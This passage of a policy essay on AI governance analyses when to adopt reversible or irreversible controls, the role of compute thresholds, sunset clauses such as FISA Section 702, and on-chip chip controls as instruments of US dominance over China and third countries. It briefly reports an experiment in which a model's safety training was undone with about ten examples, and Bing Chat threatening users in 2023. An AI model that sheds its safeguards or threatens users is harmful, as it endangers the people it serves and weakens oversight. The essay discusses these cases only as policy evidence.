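10 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) = 20

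Waiting gives up the first year but avoids the bad case:

0.6 × 9 × 10 = 54

Waiting is much better if the government can still install the control a year later. If q is the chance of losing that opportunity, waiting is worth 54 × (1 − q), which falls below 20 when q is above about 63%.

The result changes if the government can remove a bad control. If it does so after two years, installing now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52, and waiting is better only if q is below about 4%. The table gives other cases, and in every row a good control stays for all ten years.

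| Years before a bad control is gone | Value of installing now | Waiting is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Never better |
| 2 | 52 | 4% |
| 5 | 40 | 26% |
| 9 | 24 | 56% |
| 10 (never removed) | 20 | 63% |

The odds of making a mistake are the same in every row, so how quickly somebody can undo one matters more here. The nine-year row roughly fits a hardware function that lasts as long as its chip, while a location check in software belongs nearer the top of the table.

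Supporters who argue for hurrying are in effect claiming that q is high. On Ansari's schedule, work begun in 2026 would barely finish by 2032, the pessimistic date for the window to close, so a year's delay would miss it. The optimistic date, 2036, leaves time to spare. Someone who gave the pessimistic date a one-in-four chance would put q at about 25%. That would easily justify a control that officials could remove within two years, but it is far too low to justify one that would last nine.

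In this simplified model, the good and bad cases are equally large, installing or removing a control costs nothing, and one year of evidence settles which case holds. If that evidence were right only 80% of the time, waiting would be worth 36, and installing an irreversible control at once would be better once q passed 44%. The model also gives every year equal value, although a control might prevent a disaster in its first year. That year would have to be worth about 67 in the good case, instead of 10, for installing an irreversible control at once to be better than waiting with no risk of losing the chance to install it later.

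The assumption I would expect supporters to attack is that a government learns by waiting.

 

Sometimes the only way to learn anything is to run the control. Waiting a year would then leave the same gamble with nine years to run, worth 18, so installing the control at once would be slightly better.

### Two numbers for powerful models

Policymakers have had to set compute thresholds for AI models before knowing what the right numbers are. President Biden's 2023 order set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Both numbers were to apply only until the Commerce Department defined better criteria. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ and presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes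 that a developer can try to rebut this presumption.

In both cases compute was a stand-in for what a model can do. A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will take before starting it, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

But Hooker (2024) objected in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that none of these policies explained why the threshold should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. No model then in use exceeded the main American threshold, so the order was a precaution against dangers that its drafters expected from larger models. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, ran the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer that could face such rules. Cohere's briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, drew on her essay and also suggested thresholds that adjust over time.

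Part of Hooker's evidence is that small models were overtaking large ones. On one public leaderboard, the average of the best daily scores from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

Parameter count is a poor guide to training compute, though. Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. By the rule of thumb used earlier, six operations per parameter per token, Falcon, the larger model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and Llama 3 took about 7 × 10²³. The newer Llama 3 outperformed Falcon with roughly a fifth of the compute, which is a large gain in efficiency but far smaller than the 22-fold difference in size.

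Hooker's point about computation used after training has held up better. A model can reason step by step before it answers, or produce several answers and pick the best, and none of this computation counts towards a training threshold. Hooker cites an estimate that some of these methods bring gains of 5 to 20 times. If that is equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, a model trained with between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations could do what would otherwise take 10²⁶.

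*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, concludes that using more computation per answer threatens to break the whole approach of training thresholds, because it could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. A model of GPT-4's level, however, might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much computation per answer. A threshold could count this computation too, but it would then depend on how people use a model as well as on how a company trained it. To enforce it, a regulator would have to monitor customers, which a training threshold mostly avoids.

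The rules also leave a gap for modified models. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it, according to Ansari. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification is significant, so the rule doesn't cover a change that small.

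Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is an imperfect measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, recommends that regulators combine thresholds with other tools, such as tests of what models can do and perhaps the number of users. It also recommends more work on "effective compute", a measure of compute adjusted for better algorithms. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If so, new dangers would probably appear above the threshold first, even if smaller models caught up later.

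The two sides partly disagree about what a threshold is for. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026. A regulator who wanted to catch every model with that ability would then have to lower the threshold by a factor of eight. A regulator who wanted to examine only the few leading models would have to raise it as more models passed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. A fixed threshold would therefore not serve either purpose for long. It is a reasonably good way to choose which new models to examine first, but a poor way to identify the dangerous ones.

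Governments have since changed how they use thresholds more than the numbers themselves. The Commission's 2025 guidelines added 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model counts as general-purpose. In the United States, the June 2026 order on early access to new models relies on classified tests of hacking ability rather than on compute. Such tests measure a danger more directly, but a company cannot check a secret test the way it can count its own operations.

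The 10²⁶ compute threshold is still in use, although the order that introduced it as a placeholder is no longer in force. California used it in SB 53, and New York copied California's definitions. It could spread further without legislation. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a proxy for risk even where no formal threshold exists. The lock-in is mild because any one of these laws is fairly easy to amend, but each new law makes the number look better founded than it is.

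A control built into hardware could make the same assumption harder to change. If engineers designed a chip's meter to recognise only large training runs, and models' abilities came increasingly from computation done while answering, the meter would keep measuring the wrong thing for as long as the chip worked.

### How long the early rules have lasted

Most early AI rules have turned out to be easy to remove or delay. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set worldwide conditions for exporting advanced chips. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

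The EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems were due to take effect in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that postponed those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. One reason was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow did not exist. The Commission had asked for them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026.

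Vera Lúcia Raposo, a critic of the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time. If so, the EU found it easier to postpone its rules than to rewrite them, probably because rewriting them would have reopened compromises between many governments and parties. The 16-month delay gave companies relief but did not fix any duties that were badly designed.

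These cases count against the idea that AI rules lock in as soon as lawmakers pass them, but they are poor evidence that governments correct mistakes. Rules can be fragile because a new government may revoke them without learning whether they work. Trump revoked the 2023 order before the routine reports it called for had begun, so nobody could have learned from them whether the reporting was worthwhile. In the waiting model, installing a removable control is worth 52 because the government removes only bad ones. If every control disappeared after two years, whatever its merits, installing one would be worth only 4.

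The rules that were reversed quickly had also had little time to gain defenders. Controls on exporting advanced chips to China, by contrast, date from October 2022 and have survived a change of president. None of the reversals required anyone to alter a chip, whereas a function already installed in hardware would have remained in place afterward.

### An expiry date that took effect

Critics of lasting powers often cite surveillance laws that Congress passed with an expiry date, or sunset clause, and then kept renewing. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the usual example. Since 2008 it has let American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a court order for each target. The agencies had almost 350,000 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI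 can search the results for Americans' communications without a warrant.

Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026 it could not agree on another long renewal and passed two short extensions, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The expiry date then took effect, automatically repealing the section on 12 June 2026, nearly 18 years after Congress first passed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

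The surveillance continued after the repeal because a special court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, and the law keeps any existing approval in force until it expires. The court reportedly gave its latest approval in March 2026. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a calculation by the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the repeal. Two Senate committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to cover the period after that.

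Congress may well restore Section 702. In November the Attorney General and the heads of the intelligence agencies asked it to do so, and some lawmakers hoped to attach the measure to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected that attaching it would avoid a proper debate. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include it.

Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes part of the difficulty of renewing these powers to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyal mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democratic support for renewal collapsed, though leading Democrats on the intelligence committees have since resumed supporting it. A sunset clause can therefore help against an untrustworthy official as well as a mistaken rule. With a sunset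 clause, opponents only have to stop a renewal, whereas repealing a permanent law takes majorities in both houses and usually the president's signature.

The earlier deadlines also led to changes, including 56 that Congress made in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026). One put into law the FBI's internal approval procedures for searching Americans' data. The FBI reported 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. But Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that the real number may be much higher because the FBI failed to track all its searches. A renewal debate also gives the agencies a chance to ask for more power, and the 2024 law greatly widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help.

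### When a sunset clause helps

The waiting model can show when an expiry date is an advantage. Suppose the control lapses after two years unless lawmakers renew it for the other eight, and that they renew a good control with probability g and a bad one with probability b. Installing it now is then worth:

0.6 × (20 + 80g) − 0.4 × (20 + 80b) = 4 + 48g − 32b

Without a sunset clause, the same control is worth 20.

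| Chance of renewing a good control | Chance of renewing a bad control | Value with a sunset clause |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 52 |
| 90% | 50% | 31 |
| 90% | 90% | 18 |
| 50% | 90% | −1 |

A sunset clause is worth having only if lawmakers are much more likely to renew good controls than bad ones. Lobbying could easily make them more likely to renew the bad ones. Intelligence agencies campaign to keep powers they want, whether or not the public benefits. A duty on AI developers to report incidents would have wealthy opponents and few organised supporters, and the companies could end it by blocking a single renewal vote. Expiry dates therefore work better for powers that officials will fight to keep, such as authority to disable chips, than for duties that companies want to escape.

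An on-chip control would have to expire along with the law. Engineers could design it to switch off, leaving the chip fully usable, unless the chip received a signed renewal every year or two, which is the reverse of offline licensing. This would protect owners from an abandoned or abusive control, but smugglers could keep chips from contacting the renewal server and wait for the restriction to end, so the people most worried about smuggling would probably reject it.

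### Letting officials or a formula adjust the rules

The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold itself, subject to objection by Parliament or the member states' governments. In California, only the legislature can change the definitions in SB 53, though the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update them. The European method is faster, but it gives officials discretion they could misuse, for example by setting a threshold that covers an unpopular company or spares a favoured one.

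Hooker would reduce that discretion by automatically adjusting the threshold each year to a percentile of the models released. If the law covered the top 5% by training compute, it would apply to two models in a year with 40 releases and to 20 in a year with 400. A company might not know until the end of the year whether its model was covered, and developers could shift the threshold by releasing many small models. Hooker also wants to use an index of several measures instead of compute alone, which would be harder to game but would give officials more to argue about.

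A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would be more predictable. It would rise as the leading developers trained larger models, but older models would then escape scrutiny whether or not they had become less dangerous. Under any formula, regulators would have to choose between tracking the leading developers and tracking a danger.

### How much evidence to wait for

Some researchers want governments to hold off on the heaviest rules until the risks are better understood. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others argued in a 2024 article that the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave more weight to producing evidence. They want policymakers to look for ways to generate it faster where experts disagree about a risk. Stanford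 HAI, a university institute that summarised the article, suggests that governments could also help scientists reach a consensus, though it expects this to be difficult.

The waiting model supports a high standard for irreversible controls. It gives less support to waiting for consensus, which could take much longer than a year. If the answer took five years to arrive, waiting would be worth 30, compared with 20 for an irreversible control and 52 for a removable one. If it took more than about seven years, even the irreversible control would be better than waiting.

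In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) respond to the 2024 article by arguing that too high a standard of evidence can stop the evidence from ever appearing. One reason is that companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a good safety record is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke up in 1986.

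Casper and his co-authors also observe that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence. They criticise the 2024 article because five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had ties to companies that the article did not list. The article was later updated with a note that some affiliations were missing. Readers should have known about these ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong. The past bad faith of other industries is also a weak reason to dismiss researchers who ask for evidence now.

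Both groups want governments to help produce evidence, so their disagreement is narrower than it looks. Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals for producing evidence and find that the United States, the EU, China and four other countries all have substantial room to adopt such policies. Their argument is strongest for reporting duties. The main benefit of waiting is learning more, and a government will learn little if companies keep the relevant facts to themselves. A legislature can also repeal reporting duties without replacing any equipment.

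The argument is much weaker for a compulsory function in every chip. A government could learn most of what it needs to know about location checks from a trial on several thousand chips with willing customers. Extending the trial to millions of chips would show how the checks perform at scale, but would make a mistake much harder to undo.

California has tried something close to the model's one-year wait. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, saying that regulation should rest on empirical evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave the state expert advice in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The state was still able to legislate after the delay. SB 53 is lighter than SB 1047, though it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to better evidence and how much to industry pressure. Incident reports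 under SB 53 will provide some of the evidence Newsom had found missing, but the state had to pass a law before it could collect them.

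## Controls seen as instruments of one state's dominance

Californians can ask their legislature to repeal SB 53 if it turns out to be a mistake, but companies and governments in countries such as Brazil and India have no vote on an American chip control. A foreign government can still refuse to help enforce the control, or pay someone to make chips without it. Its choice will depend partly on whether it sees the control as a fair precaution against dangerous AI or as a way to keep the United States ahead.

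### Rightful, accepted and effective

Legitimacy has two senses, which people often confuse in arguments about AI controls. An authority is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make its rules, and in the descriptive sense if the people under it believe it has that right. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane drew this distinction for international institutions in 2006. A ban on selling chips to a bioweapons laboratory could be justified even if the laboratory's government denounced it, and a popular rule could be unjust.

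A control can also be effective without being legitimate in either sense. The American ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China works, to the extent it does, because Nvidia has to obey American law, whether or not Chinese officials think the ban is fair.

One objection is that a control resting on one state's chokepoint would serve that state's interests. Other governments would notice, withhold cooperation and pay for substitutes. As the substitutes spread, the control would stop working, and the resentment it caused would make a later treaty on AI harder to reach.

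This is mainly a prediction about how governments behave, so it needs only the descriptive sense of legitimacy. A government that thinks a control is unfair will build its own chips even if it is mistaken. The prediction could also fail if the control really was unfair but nobody could do anything about it.

### What American officials say the controls are for

A foreign official who wanted evidence that the controls protect American primacy could quote Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate committee that held a hearing on Nvidia on 3 December 2026. Scott opened the hearing by saying the AI race was about "preserving our sovereignty and dominance for generations to come", according to Hendrix's transcript. He was speaking to an American audience, however, and one speech is not enough to establish the purpose of a law.

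The Trump administration made a similar case in more careful words in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security" (quoted in Geopolitechs, *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, 2025). The government's deal to take 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from certain Chinese sales also gave it a financial interest.

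A control that serves American interests can also serve other people's. If a location check kept AI chips away from a terrorist group, for example, Brazilians would be safer too. But the statements do show that present controls are meant to favour one state, so the objection's premise is true of export policy. The premise would be much weaker for a rule that bound American companies as tightly as foreign ones.

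### SWIFT and weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a network that companies built for convenience can give a state power over other states. Newcomers to such networks tend to connect where most others already are, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can gather information from what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut a rival off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Both require domestic laws and institutions that let the state give the hub orders.

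One of their two main cases is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. A bank without it finds business abroad very difficult. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT records to trace terrorist funds, and the public learned of this only in 2006. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that the EU had put under sanctions. They regained access in 2016 after a nuclear agreement with Iran, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and SWIFT suspended many of the banks again that November.

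European governments had wanted to keep the agreement alive. France's finance minister protested that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". Farrell and Newman argue that Washington can use both effects in financial messaging only as long as its allies consent, though the events of 2018 suggest that this consent can be very reluctant. They find that on the internet, by contrast, the United States could gather information without its allies but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off.

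Governments have built substitutes for SWIFT. Russia began work on its own messaging system in 2014, and China launched a cross-border payment system in 2015. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX to trade with Iran, which completed one transaction before it closed in 2023. Most international banks still use SWIFT. A chokepoint can therefore survive many years of resentment.

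AI chips are easier to replace than SWIFT in one respect. A bank joins SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a data centre full of Huawei chips works whatever chips other data centres buy. But a factory for advanced chips is far harder to build than a messaging system, and programmers' familiarity with Nvidia's software discourages customers from switching, much as SWIFT's membership does.

On-chip controls would make the two cases more alike. An export ban gives the United States leverage only before a sale, because chips already delivered keep working. A chip that reported its location would keep supplying information after the sale, and one with an off-switch could be disabled at any time. Buyers would be in a position somewhat like that of SWIFT members, though they would have paid for the hardware.

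### Which countries host AI chips

Most countries have little compute of their own to regulate. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins listed every cloud region (a cluster of linked data centres near a named city) where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered services in October 2023. They also checked which of five Nvidia AI chips customers could rent in each region. Only 39 countries had a cloud region, and only 30 had one with AI chips.

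| Place | Regions with AI chips | Regions with the A100 (2020) | Regions with the H100 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| United States | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| European Union | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| India | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Brazil | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| South Africa | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Africa's only region was in South Africa, and it offered a chip from 2017. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with chips suited to training models the "Compute North". Countries with older chips, suited mostly to running finished models, are the "Compute South", and the rest are "Compute Deserts".

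The count treats a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with tens of thousands, and it leaves out private clusters and Google's own chips. The United States is much further ahead when measured by performance. It has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing and China has about 15%, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The count is also three years old, and the Gulf in particular has bought many chips since.

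Lehdonvirta and colleagues care where AI infrastructure is located because a country that hosts it "can enforce compliance" with its own rules, as Lehdonvirta told TIME. A country in the Compute Desert cannot, and has to accept rules that others make. Hosting gives only partial control, since Amazon's servers in São Paulo are subject to Brazilian law but Amazon also has to obey American orders. On-chip controls would weaken the host's control further, because whoever held the keys could act on a chip in any country without the local government's help.

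### Vipra's case against chip controls

Jai Vipra, writing at a law school in Rio de Janeiro, makes the objection most fully in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024). All the most advanced AI chips use American technology at some stage, so Vipra argues that the US government could impose hardware controls worldwide by making them a condition of export. It already regulates some foreign-made chips this way, through a rule that covers products made with American technology.

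Vipra expects three kinds of harm even if the controls protected data well. Governments would use the controls for more than their stated purpose, and might shut down ordinary commercial activity to help favoured companies. Chipmakers would gain power over how customers use hardware they have bought, much as digital locks on films and software have tied customers to particular suppliers. Other countries would trust the United States less.

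Supporters of on-chip controls say the chips could help rival countries check one another's compliance with an agreement. Vipra replies that if the United States can impose the controls alone, nobody else can verify that it is not also making chips without them or keeping a secret means of monitoring. Vipra adds that trust has to exist before an international agreement, and that taking a general technology away from other countries is a poor way to build that trust.

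Most technical fixes don't solve the problem of exempt chips. Published designs and random scans can show that a particular chip matches its maker's description, but they can't show that no other chips exist. A small hidden stock would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The 69 million chip-hours given earlier for such a run equal about 32,000 chips running for 90 days, which is about 0.2% of the world's stock at the start of 2026, measured in H100s. To be sure that nobody had set that many aside, inspectors would have to account for nearly every advanced chip on Earth, probably by counting them at the factory.

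The exemption might not even be secret. Millions of older chips have no such controls, and the United States owns most of them. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act also does not require checks on chips inside the United States. That is reasonable in a law meant to stop smuggling rather than restrain Americans, but it would be unacceptable in an arms-control agreement, where each side accepts limits because the other does.

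I find Vipra's claim that trust must come first harder to accept.

 

The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other when they signed their first treaty limiting strategic arms in 1972, and each relied largely on its own satellites to check the other. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles added on-site inspections. Verification partly replaced trust, but neither side had to verify the treaties using equipment that only the other could make. A Chinese inspector who used American chips to verify limits on AI would have to rely on such equipment.

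Vipra's last argument is that if AI is valuable enough for the United States to restrict, it is valuable enough for China to spend enormous sums on making its own chips. The controls would then fail, while governments and companies kept the new powers over everyone else. Vipra does not think separate national industries are bad in themselves, since they could give customers more choice and make AI companies easier to regulate.

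Vipra cites Indian and European work on RISC-V, a free standard for how software instructs a chip, as evidence that other countries are also reducing their dependence. But India launched its RISC-V programme in April 2022, and the European recommendations that Vipra cites date from that September. Neither can have been a response to the first American controls on AI chips for China, which came in October, although the restrictions on Huawei that began in 2019 may have influenced both.

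### The tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers by their access to advanced chips. The United States and 18 allies could buy them almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy none. Every other country was in a middle tier, where India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same default limit as Malta. That limit allowed each country to buy 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, half the number in the single cluster used as an example earlier.

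The limits were negotiable. Small orders did not count towards them, a government could double its country's allowance by signing an agreement with Washington, and a company that met strict security standards could apply to buy far more. *The Open-Weight Paradox* interprets this as a willingness to trade market access for compliance that outsiders can verify.

Friendly governments objected to the rule. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, which excluded Poland. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners said they were concerned and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. When the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, it said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

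So other governments do notice, and in this case an American government agreed with them that the resentment was a drawback of the rule. The rule had also offended Nvidia and other American companies, which may have mattered more to its repeal. No one can say whether the middle tier would have turned to Chinese chips, because the rule never took effect and Huawei could hardly supply China itself in early 2025.

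### China's summons of Nvidia

China has reacted to on-chip controls that do not exist yet. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 chip (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The American government had lifted its ban on selling the chip to China only about two weeks earlier.

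The regulator's notice cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and a claim by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Geopolitechs considers the American plans for location checks the key reason for the summons. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested Chinese-made ones for sensitive posts.

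Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, and the regulator had made no evidence public, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Washington would have learned very little from a location check on an H20 sold lawfully in China, because the chip was supposed to be there. But the Chip Security Act included a study of ways to change how smuggled chips function, and a Chinese buyer had good reason to worry about what that study might lead to.

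A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, but it can come before a formal review. In 2023 such a review led China to bar operators of critical infrastructure from buying from the American memory-chip maker Micron. This time officials acted more quietly. By 12 August they had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

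Beijing had a commercial reason to say this whether or not it believed it, because every H20 a Chinese company rejected was a possible sale for Huawei. Its later conduct suggests the fear was limited or at least negotiable. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could buy some of Nvidia's stronger H200 chips. Each company had to say how many it needed and why. A government convinced that Washington could switch the chips off would probably not have let its leading AI companies depend on them, though it might accept the risk for a limited number.

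Proposals for on-chip controls cause diplomatic problems before anyone builds the controls. These proposals gave the Chinese government a respectable security argument for a policy it also wanted for industrial reasons.

### How much of China's chip effort the controls caused

China wanted its own chip industry well before the United States restricted AI chips. The government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and included targets for domestic production in its 2015 industrial plan. By 2019, Huawei was selling a chip for training AI models. That year the United States began cutting Huawei off from American technology, and the wider controls on AI chips followed in October 2022.

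Beijing wanted self-sufficiency in chips before the controls, but for years Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips because they were better. Jensen Huang says in an Associated Press story, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. He has an interest in blaming the controls for his company's losses, but nobody seriously disputes that Nvidia dominated. Once the controls limited access to Nvidia's chips, Huawei gained customers.

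In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% of the data-centre AI chips shipped in China and Huawei had 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year before, which implies a drop of about 530,000. Huawei's shipments rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000, so Huawei replaced at most about half of what Nvidia lost. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

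The brokerage Bernstein, quoted in the Associated Press story, had forecast that Nvidia's share for the whole of 2026 would be around 8%. Chinese chips replaced Nvidia's much more slowly than that in the first half of the year. Chip counts also overstate the Chinese suppliers' position, because many of their chips are weaker than Nvidia's. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) makes the same distinction between the market as a whole and the training of the most advanced models. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips, but analysts told the Associated Press that training models like DeepSeek's still relied on Nvidia.

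American restrictions account for only part of Nvidia's recent losses in China. President Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in December 2025, but Chinese authorities were slow to let the chips in, and by May 2026 Nvidia had earned nothing from them there. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's falling share to both American restrictions and Beijing's promotion of local chips. During the months IDC measured, the American government was still blocking Nvidia's best chips and the Chinese government was holding up the next best.

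Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing changed its position in July to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and was still aiming for self-sufficiency. The expected total was below 200,000 chips, whereas a single data centre can hold more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence is thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

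These facts support both sides. Nearly four years after the main controls began, Chinese laboratories were still short of compute, so the controls had worked without Chinese consent. But when Washington relaxed them for the H200, the old market did not come back. A state can lose a chokepoint by using it, and relaxing the controls later may not restore it.

China was responding to bans and proposals. The chips in question had no on-chip controls that the American government could operate, so this evidence does not measure the effect of such controls. A mandatory off-switch could lead countries that the bans did not affect to switch to alternative chips faster.

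### Third countries

Companies outside China already bear part of the cost of American policy. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A Malaysian provider that earned 60% of its revenue from Chinese customers would have to give up about 22% of its total revenue to comply, assuming its other revenue stayed the same. No Malaysian law requires this, but the provider would have few other places to buy comparable chips.

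Some governments accept American conditions because they want the hardware. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. Accepting these terms is little evidence that either government believes in the controls. *The Compute Hierarchy*, an essay from the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS, treats the concentration of chips and cloud services in a few companies as a form of structural power. The Emirati government could share this view and still accept the conditions to get the chips.

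*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is more favourable to chip controls. Gomes shares Vipra's worry about dependence on a few countries, but wants governments to build controls into chips as long as many countries share authority over them. The paper also cites Quansah, who wrote in a Carnegie Endowment piece on Africa that DeepSeek's R1 model had weakened the assumption that only rich countries and large companies would have advanced AI. For a country with almost no AI chips, a free Chinese model that runs on modest hardware is a substitute too, and chip controls would do little to stop it.

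Both authors reject American control, but only Vipra rejects the controls themselves, so it would be misleading to speak of a single view from the Global South.

Allies worry mainly about the off-switch. Gomes cites Lennart Heim's observation that even friendly countries might avoid chips that another government could disable remotely. They would concede much less by accepting a location check. The check could even widen their access to chips, as its supporters argue, and a buyer limited to 50,000 chips might gladly accept one in exchange for being allowed 100,000. But the buyer has to believe that the check will not become an off-switch and that the promised sales will follow.

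### Whether resentment would prevent a treaty

China has challenged the American controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and proposed another international forum. Its WTO complaint, filed in December 2022, accused the United States, in Vipra's summary, of using controls meant for security and non-proliferation to protect its commercial lead. The American government answered that national security was not a matter for the WTO to judge. The complaint is unlikely to produce a binding result because the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019.

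In July 2025, five days before the regulator summoned Nvidia, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The proposal is some evidence that the controls have not ended China's interest in international rules. It is also a bid for leadership, and Washington could distrust a body based in Shanghai just as Beijing distrusts American chips.

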